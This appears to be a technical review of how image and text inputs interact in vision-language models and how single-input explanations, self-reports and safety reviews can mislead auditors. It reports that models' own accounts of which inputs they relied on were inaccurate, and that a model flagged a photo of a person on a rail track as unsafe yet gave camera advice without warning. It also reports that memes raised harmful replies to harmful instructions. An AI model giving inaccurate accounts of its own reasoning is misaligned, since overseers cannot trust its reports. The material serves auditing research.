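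Other heads can also compensate for an intervention. In the "Sally" example, the researchers had to steer 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. The method also depends on how well the features describe the network's activity. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to split the score into interpretable parts, by finding small subspaces in which query and key features align.

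### Where vision-language models combine image and text

A vision-language model produces its answer from the last token of the prompt. That token can attend directly to the image, or it can get visual information through the words of the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced both routes in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on the same question with two images that required different answers. They then copied the activity at the question's words, in every layer, from one run into the other and checked which image the answer matched. The table shows how often it matched the image from the run that supplied the copied activity.

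| Task | Simple synthetic images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Describe how two objects are arranged | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The route therefore depended on the task and sometimes on the kind of image. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming toward the route through the question.

When the researchers blocked the direct route, the model could still perform well by using the other one, so under blocking the two routes acted like an OR gate. Salazar and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which reached conflicting conclusions about which route models use, relied on blocking. Blocking a route shows whether a model can perform well without it, but is a poor guide to whether the model normally uses it.

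Studies also disagree about where in the network image and text combine. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026), Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues replaced the processing of image tokens with average activity in a growing range of layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy began to break down when the range reached roughly layers 14 to 21, while many early and late layers made little difference. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) also places the combination mainly in intermediate layers. But *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that attention between image and text becomes significant only in the final blocks.

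Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that removing a vision-language direction did the most damage to spatial reasoning at layers 3 to 8 in Qwen3-VL and layers 21 to 28 in BAGEL and Janus-Pro. The paper links the difference to where each design feeds visual information into the language model.

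These experiments show where visual information travels and where the model depends on it, but an additive model would depend on it too. Salazar and colleagues kept the question the same in each pair of runs, so they measured the effect of changing the image for a given question. Locating an interaction would require changing the question as well and calculating the second difference at each layer.

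Chowdhury and colleagues came closer by patching the image tokens, the text tokens, and both. With the unpatched model, that makes four conditions, but they used the results to find computation the model could skip. Calculating an interaction from accuracy would also be risky. Suppose accuracy on yes-or-no questions is 0.85 normally, 0.60 with the image patched, and 0.50 with either the text or both patched. The interaction is 0.85 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.25, but it could arise just because a model that is already guessing has no more accuracy to lose.

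Studies of individual units often leave out one of the four conditions. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes "multi-modal neurons" that respond strongly to both image and text tokens, such as a neuron that responds to pictures of doughnuts and to the word "doughnut". A neuron that responds to either the picture or the word may not respond more strongly to the two together.

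*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a version of the Stroop task, in which a word's color can conflict with its meaning. It identified features for the color red by comparing words printed in red that didn't say "red" with words that were neither red nor said "red". It identified features for the word "red" in a similar way, and the two sets partly overlapped. These comparisons use three of the four combinations of color and word. Measuring an interaction would also require the fourth, the word "red" printed in red.

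### An earlier comparison with brain recordings

Researchers have also used multimodal networks to look for places in the human brain that combine vision and language. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) analyzed recordings from 1,090 electrodes in seven young people with epilepsy as they watched movies. The researchers predicted the activity at each electrode from the internal states of networks given the same frames and dialogue. They counted an electrode as a candidate site of integration if a multimodal network predicted its activity better than vision-only and language-only networks did.

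The study reported an average of 141 candidate sites, or 12.94%, but most of these came from weak tests. One test compared two vision networks, one of which had also been trained on captions. Neither network received the dialogue as input, so the caption-trained network's better predictions could come from improved visual features without any interaction between the movie's images and words.

The strictest test required a multimodal network to do better than concatenated vision and language features, which an additive model can use. The paper reports that 12 electrodes passed in its text but 28 in its table. Twelve is more likely to be right, because only the 12 electrodes that had passed an earlier test were eligible. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot show what these sites do or how they cause any effect.

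### Superadditive units in small trained networks

A more direct approach is to train a network on a task that requires combining inputs in a known way. In *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024) trained small networks of simulated spiking neurons to use two channels, such as sight and sound, to judge whether something was moving left or right. Some networks had a layer of units that received both channels. Others kept the channels separate until a final step that could only add them.

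In the classical version of the task, the best strategy is to add the evidence from the two channels. Networks with the shared layer got 93.4% right, and networks without it got 93.9%. In another version, each channel contained equal numbers of left and right signals, so neither was informative alone. The correct direction was the one both channels signaled at the same moment more often. Networks with the shared layer got 96.0% right, while those without it got 50.4%, which is chance level.

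Ghosh and colleagues derived a formula for weighting such coincidences. If *x* channels point in the same direction at one moment, the evidence for that direction is, apart from a constant,

$$\ln(1 + b\,e^{cx})$$

The constants *b* and *c* depend on the task. With *b* = 0.01 and *c* = 3, for example, two signals that arrive at different moments provide 0.18 each, or 0.37 in total. If they arrive together, they provide 1.62. The exact curve matters little, since networks with other nonlinear functions did equally well.

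Nonlinear fusion usually had only a small advantage over adding in more realistic settings. In a simulated hunt, a predator had to detect prey and judge its direction. Across 2,836 versions of this task, the median advantage was 0.73 percentage points and the largest was 13.7. Nonlinear fusion helped most when the prey's signals were rare but reliable.

Combining signals across time can also matter. In *Fusing multisensory signals across channels and time*, Anil, Goodman and Ghosh (2025) studied prey that emit signals in bursts. Ghosh and Butler report that networks with a memory of earlier signals did significantly better than networks that processed each moment separately and added up the results.

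Most units that received both channels were superadditive, with only slight differences between tasks. They were common even in networks trained on the classical task, where adding the channels is enough. Superadditive units are therefore poor evidence that a network's behavior depends on an interaction.

Ghosh and colleagues then removed units to see which ones mattered. When signals were rare, accuracy fell most after they removed the most superadditive units, but when signals were frequent, it fell most after they removed the least superadditive ones. Superadditive units can therefore contribute to performance on a task that benefits from nonlinear fusion. But removing a unit also removes its responses to each channel alone, as well as other properties that may matter more, such as how quickly it forgets earlier input. Ghosh and colleagues describe additivity as a proxy for such properties.

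Superadditive units accompany joint behavior, and removing them can impair it, but this does not show that the superadditive part of their response causes it. Activation patching could test that. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 with neither input, 2 with either one alone and 12 with both. In the run with both inputs, a researcher could set the unit to 4, the value it would have if its responses to the two inputs simply added, and leave its responses to single inputs unchanged. If the joint behavior disappeared, the extra 8 would be part of its cause. If it remained, other units might be compensating, so the researcher would need to repeat the test on groups of units.

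## Cases in which single-source explanations mislead auditors

Few auditors can overwrite units inside a model. Most have to rely on explanations that someone else has tested, the model's own account of its answer, or separate checks of each input. Any of these can point to the wrong cause when the inputs act jointly.

### Testing an explanation one modality at a time

A deletion test checks whether a heatmap is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. The tester masks the highest-ranked image patches first and records how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. An insertion test starts from a fully masked image and adds the highest-ranked patches first, so confidence should rise early if the heatmap is good. Researchers often subtract the average confidence in the deletion test from the average in the insertion test and treat a higher result as better. The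 same tests work on the words of a question while the image stays unchanged.

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) shows that deletion and insertion tests fail when the modalities are redundant. Suppose a model can answer with complete confidence from either the image or the text alone. The text stays in place while the tester masks or adds image patches, so confidence remains at 1 throughout. Every heatmap, whether perfect or random, therefore gets the worst possible deletion score, a perfect insertion score, and a difference of zero between the two.

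In one example from Ky and colleagues, a model is asked whether a photograph contains a tennis racket, and a box that a person drew around the racket serves as the explanation for its answer. Masking the boxed area hardly changes the model's confidence. Ky and colleagues treat the box as correct and attribute this result to a flaw in the test. But the box shows where the racket is, which may not be what the model used. If the model guessed from the question alone, the test correctly showed that the box does not explain the answer. Image tests that leave the text in place cannot distinguish this case from one in which the test is flawed.

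The researchers then compared eight explanation methods and a random baseline on three vision-language models. They ranked all nine once with the image test and once with the text test. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.06, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of 17 of the 36 pairs. The rankings agreed more on MMStar, a set of questions chosen to require the image, where tau was 0.50.

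Redundancy probably explains part of this disagreement. For Qwen2.5-VL, all nine methods scored within 0.01 of zero on the image test in all three question sets, so their ranking was mostly noise. But a method could also be good at finding the right patches and bad at finding the right words, in which case the rankings should differ.

One result also suggests a fault in the text test. A random ranking of words should average about zero, because the words removed and the words kept are both random selections. For LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, the random ranking averaged −0.633, and the paper does not explain why.

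### A joint test and its blind spot

Ky and colleagues propose masking patches and words together. Let *I*ₖ and *T*ₖ be the top-ranked share *k* of the patches and words, and let ∅ stand for a fully masked modality. The metric calculates a second difference while removing these inputs from the full prompt, and another while adding them to a fully masked one:

$$D(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

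$$A(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \varnothing) - f(\varnothing, T_k) + f(\varnothing, \varnothing)$$

$$F_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big[D(k) + A(k)\big]\,dk$$

This works well when the inputs are synergistic. Suppose the score is 1 if a particular patch and a particular word are both present, and 0 otherwise. An explanation that ranks both first gets a score of about 1, while a random one averages 1/3.

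However, it does not solve the redundancy problem. If either the patch or the word is enough on its own, both second differences are negative. The correct explanation then scores about −1 and a random one averages −1/3, so the metric ranks the random one higher. An auditor could avoid this error by calculating the ordinary four-cell interaction first. If that interaction is negative, a good explanation should make the metric more negative.

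To validate the metric, the researchers compared it with the Shapley interaction index on 200 image-text inputs. Calculating the index for every patch and word was impossible, so they formed eight groups: the top-ranked patches, the top-ranked words, and six mixtures of the remaining patches and words. The rank correlation between the metric and the index was 0.92, and the metric took 11 seconds per input, compared with 281 for the index.

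A high correlation is unsurprising because the two measures overlap. The index averages the second difference between the top patches and the top words over all 64 combinations of the other six groups. The metric uses two of those combinations, all six present and all six masked, which carry two-sevenths of the index's weight. The correlation was also 0.90 for random explanations. The validation shows that the metric approximates the index well, but it didn't test either measure on a case with a planted cause.

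The next table gives the average scores. The last column is the advantage over random explanations, statistically adjusted for differences between models, datasets and inputs.

| Method | Average score | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
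| GradCAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

The top three methods follow information through the model's attention layers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, which were designed for vision-language models, barely beat random explanations. Ky and colleagues suggest that these two methods favor conspicuous objects. In one example, the question was how many scarves were in a picture, and both methods highlighted a bright red mat.

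AttnLRP's advantage was less than a quarter of the standard deviation of individual scores (about 0.13), so the ranking is a poor guide to how far to trust any one explanation. AttnLRP came first on only one of the three datasets, and Grad×Rollout came first on the other two. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. On MMStar, random explanations of an InternVL model scored 0.172, while the highest score any method achieved on the other two models was 0.079.

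The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers. The study also used only one scale (probability) and one kind of mask per modality (blurred patches for images and padding tokens for text), and the choice of scale or mask can change the sign of an interaction. One can reasonably conclude that methods built for vision-language models are not automatically better, but the evidence for choosing AttnLRP in particular is weak.

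### Asking the model which inputs it used

An auditor could also ask the model what its answer depended on. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested such accounts in ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the model listed a film's genres based on its plot summary and poster. It also had to state which genres it would have listed from each alone. The researchers then ran the model on each input separately. If neither actual answer matched the joint answer, they recorded that the model had needed both inputs.

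| What was enough for the joint answer | Models' accounts | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither one alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

An auditor who relied on the models' accounts would therefore greatly underestimate how often both inputs were necessary. These figures are totals, so they don't show how often a model was right about a particular film.

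An output can require both inputs even if they do not interact. Suppose the summary alone leads to "drama", the poster alone to "horror", and the two together to "drama, horror". Both inputs are necessary for the combined output, but each may have added its own genre regardless of what the other contained.

The models were no better at predicting the effect of an input they had not received. In the film task, they predicted that adding the missing input would change their answer in a median of 9.6% of cases, but it did so in 70.1%. Across all four tasks, the actual rate exceeded the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. Part of the gap came from a sentence in the prompt telling models that repeating their current answer was acceptable. Removing it for two models raised the median prediction on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, but predictions were still usually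 too low.

A model's statement that it lacks information is more useful. When models said this about a film, adding the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But they had given this warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed, so an auditor should take the warning seriously but not be reassured by its absence.

The accounts did better on 55 driving questions, for which the researchers divided six camera views into two sets. When an account named exactly one set, it named the one containing the evidence 97.3% of the time. Removing each set and checking whether the answer changed identified the right set in 86.9% of the corresponding cases. The models may have been describing where the evidence was, which is easier than describing what their own answers depended on.

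Asking a model for an account also changes its behavior. It lowered the open-weight models' task performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points, though the main findings held when the researchers used the same prompt for the accounts and the experiments. Most runs had reasoning mode turned off. Turning it on for two small Gemma 4 models made almost no difference, but the researchers did not test it on the other eight.

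### Safety reviews that check each input separately

The image-text pairs in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* can pass a review that checks the image and text separately. People wrote 167 of these cases themselves and created the rest with help from GPT-4o, which proposed questions about 1,019 ordinary images. An automatic check of the text alone rejected only 55 of the questions, but human reviewers, who also looked at the images and judged difficulty and quality, kept 102 of the remaining 964. GPT-4V, the best of 15 models from 2024 and earlier, answered 53.29% of the human-written cases safely.

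To show why a model failed on these cases, and not just that it did, a benchmark needs matched cases that differ in only one input. *Multimodal Situational Safety* introduces MSSBench, which pairs a request with a safe image and an unsafe one. In its chat section, both cases use the same words, so no text-only rule can separate them, but a rule that looks only at the image could, for example by flagging every photograph of a cliff.

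The Hateful Memes dataset, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes as containing 10,000 image-text pairs, also changes the text. Some of its hateful memes have a harmless variant with a different image or caption, so a model that uses only one modality will make mistakes. A model that adds separate image and text scores and applies a cutoff could still pass, as it could with the hazardous scenes and requests to act.

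#### Clues outside the scene

Even matched cases can contain accidental clues. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found that the unsafe images in MSSBench's chat section tended to be larger. A rule that labeled an image unsafe if it had a side longer than 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%.

The commercial models did not necessarily use image size. On 88 pairs selected so that the size rule did no better than chance, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, the same as before. An auditor needs this kind of control to tell whether a high score reflects understanding of the scene.

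The wording of a request can also reveal the answer. In the part of MSSBench that tests household robots, the requests in a pair often differ. When Barrios and Barrios kept only pairs with identical requests, all 14 open models they tested performed close to chance. On another benchmark, HoliSafe, the median model still ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 83.1% of the time after the image was removed. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that HoliSafe deliberately includes openly harmful text. A model's overall score on HoliSafe therefore should not count as evidence of joint reasoning.

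A reviewer's conclusion also depends on which output they score. In one MSSBench pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. One photograph places the user above a rail yard, and the other places them on the track. When the prompt asked for a safety label, LFM2.5-VL-3B gave "unsafe" a probability of 1.8% for the first photograph and 70.4% for the second. But when the user asked only for camera settings, the model provided them for the second photograph without mentioning the track. A reviewer who looked only at the labels would conclude that the model had handled the danger.

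#### Blaming the text by elimination

An audit can easily overlook a joint cause, as a study of GPT-4o mini illustrates. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked the model to classify about 500 items from the Hateful Memes dataset and collected 144 refusals. They then sent each refused image without its caption. The model refused 72 of these images again, and the researchers attributed those refusals to the image. It accepted the other 72, so they attributed the original refusals to the text "by elimination". They concluded that two separate filters screen images and text before the model considers them together.

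The process of elimination does not work because there was no text-only run. If the model accepts the image alone, the text may have caused the refusal, or the model may refuse only the combination. Sending the 72 captions alone would have helped distinguish these explanations. The other 72 cases are also uncertain because the model may refuse each input on its own, so removing the image might not prevent a refusal.

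The image-only test also used a different instruction. The original prompt asked for a five-step analysis of hate speech, while the new one asked the model only to analyze the image. Some refusals may have disappeared because of this change. Separate filters could still exist, but the experiment cannot establish that they do.

#### When an image makes harmful text more effective

Testing only the text can also underestimate a known risk. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, gave models harmful and harmless instructions, with and without a related meme. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful replies to 18.10% of the harmful instructions without a meme and 50.85% with one. For harmless instructions, the rates were 0.13% and 0.18%. The second difference is

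$$50.85 - 18.10 - 0.18 + 0.13 = 32.70 \text{ percentage points}$$

The interaction is also positive in log-odds, at about 1.2, but this estimate is imprecise because the harmless instructions produced so few harmful replies. The harmless instructions were separate cases, not edited versions of the harmful ones, so this is a comparison between groups.

The harmful text here should fail a review by itself, unlike the inputs in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*. But an auditor who estimated the risk from the text alone would get 18% instead of 51%. Having the model describe the meme before it received the instruction reduced the rate to 31.20%.

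### The case against single-modality explanations

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on single-modality explanations for multimodal models. In one example, a speaker uses positive words in a sarcastic tone. An explanation of the transcript alone would present the words as evidence of positive sentiment. This is misleading because it leaves out the interaction between words and tone, in which the tone reverses the words' effect.

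In Agarwal's pneumonia example, the model ignores the X-ray and relies on the word "cough", so the two inputs don't interact. A single-source attribution that measured both inputs on the same scale would give the X-ray zero and expose the shortcut. Separate heatmaps for each input mislead the doctor because nothing indicates that the X-ray had no effect on the diagnosis.

Agarwal also sets requirements for better explanations. If removing a modality changes the output, the explanation should change accordingly. The highlighted parts should be both sufficient and necessary for the answer. Small changes to an input that preserve its meaning should not greatly change the explanation.

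Agarwal calls the requirement about sufficient and necessary parts "synergistic faithfulness", but the proposed test changes only one modality at a time, so it has the same weakness as the deletion test when the inputs are redundant. Ky and colleagues use the same name for their joint metric, which measures something different.

The main reply to Agarwal is that single-source explanations remain valid when a model is nearly additive, as the glioma models described earlier appeared to be. Abandoning these explanations altogether would be excessive, but before relying on one, an auditor should check that the interaction is small in that case, because a low average interaction can hide exceptions.

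### Evidence that people are misled

Most of this evidence concerns metrics and models. Ky and colleagues did not show their explanations to anyone, and Javadov and colleagues compared models' statements with their behavior. Agarwal recommends collecting feedback from clinicians and other users but reports none. Selvanayagam and Kurti come closest to a real example of people misreading a single-source test, though their conclusion might still be right.

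*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is a related study that included people, but it tested ratings of words, not explanations. Fifty participants rated how easily words evoke a mental image while seeing either a white picture or a photograph retrieved for the word. The photographs often made models' ratings less accurate, especially for words that are hard to picture, but the study found no comparable effect in people.

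A direct test of whether single-source explanations mislead auditors would give auditors an explanation and ask them to predict what happens when they remove an input. The synergistic, additive and redundant models compared earlier would be suitable, because their Shapley values are identical but removing the photograph affects each one differently. There is good reason to expect that these explanations mislead auditors, but without such a study there is no measurement of how often they do or how much harm results.

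### A worked audit of one answer

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model advised a user to serve the moldy dish. The auditor samples 200 replies in each condition and counts how many advise serving the food. Judging the replies themselves avoids the problem with the train photographs, where a safety label gave a better impression than the answer did. The auditor counts the same advice when the food is fresh, although it is then harmless.

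The auditor tries two kinds of masking because even uninformative images can have different effects. When Jiang and colleagues had InternVL3 rate the concreteness of words on a five-point scale, its typical error was 0.88 with no image, 1.00 with a white image and 1.70 with an image of random noise.

The first masking uses a blank image and a request with no specific content. The second uses a photograph of the same dish when fresh and a request to describe the dish. Both share the original prompt, so there are seven conditions and 1,400 replies in total. The scores below are illustrative, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

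| | Blank replacements | Realistic replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither original input | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Original photograph only | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Original question only | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Both original inputs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interaction in probability | +0.75 (0.67 to 0.83) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Interaction in log-odds | +3.65 (2.6 to 4.7) | −1.70 (−3.1 to −0.3) |

Changing the scale does not affect the sign, but changing the masking reverses it. Both results are correct, because they answer different questions.

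When blanks stand in for removed inputs, the model rarely gives serving advice unless it has both a picture of food and a question about serving it. A useful assistant should behave this way with any dish. An auditor who stopped here might report a dangerous synergy and recommend blocking serving questions that come with pictures of food.

With realistic replacements, the model gives serving advice for 98% of requests about the fresh dish and 90% of requests about the moldy one. The mold made the advice only slightly less frequent, when it should have prevented it. A leave-one-out explanation would assign 0.85 to the question and −0.08 to the photograph, which might lead the auditor to restrict a question that is usually harmless.

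The auditor can conclude that, for this photograph and question, the model treats moldy food almost as if it were fresh. The remedy is to make the model respond to visible mold when someone asks about serving food. This doesn't require blocking the question or removing the photograph.

These results do not show whether the model failed to recognize the mold or recognized it and gave the advice anyway. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports that models do better on MSSBench when they receive accurate captions, so the auditor could replace the photograph with a written description that mentions the mold. If the rate of serving advice falls sharply, the model probably has trouble recognizing mold in photographs. If the rate stays near 90%, better image recognition is unlikely to solve the problem.
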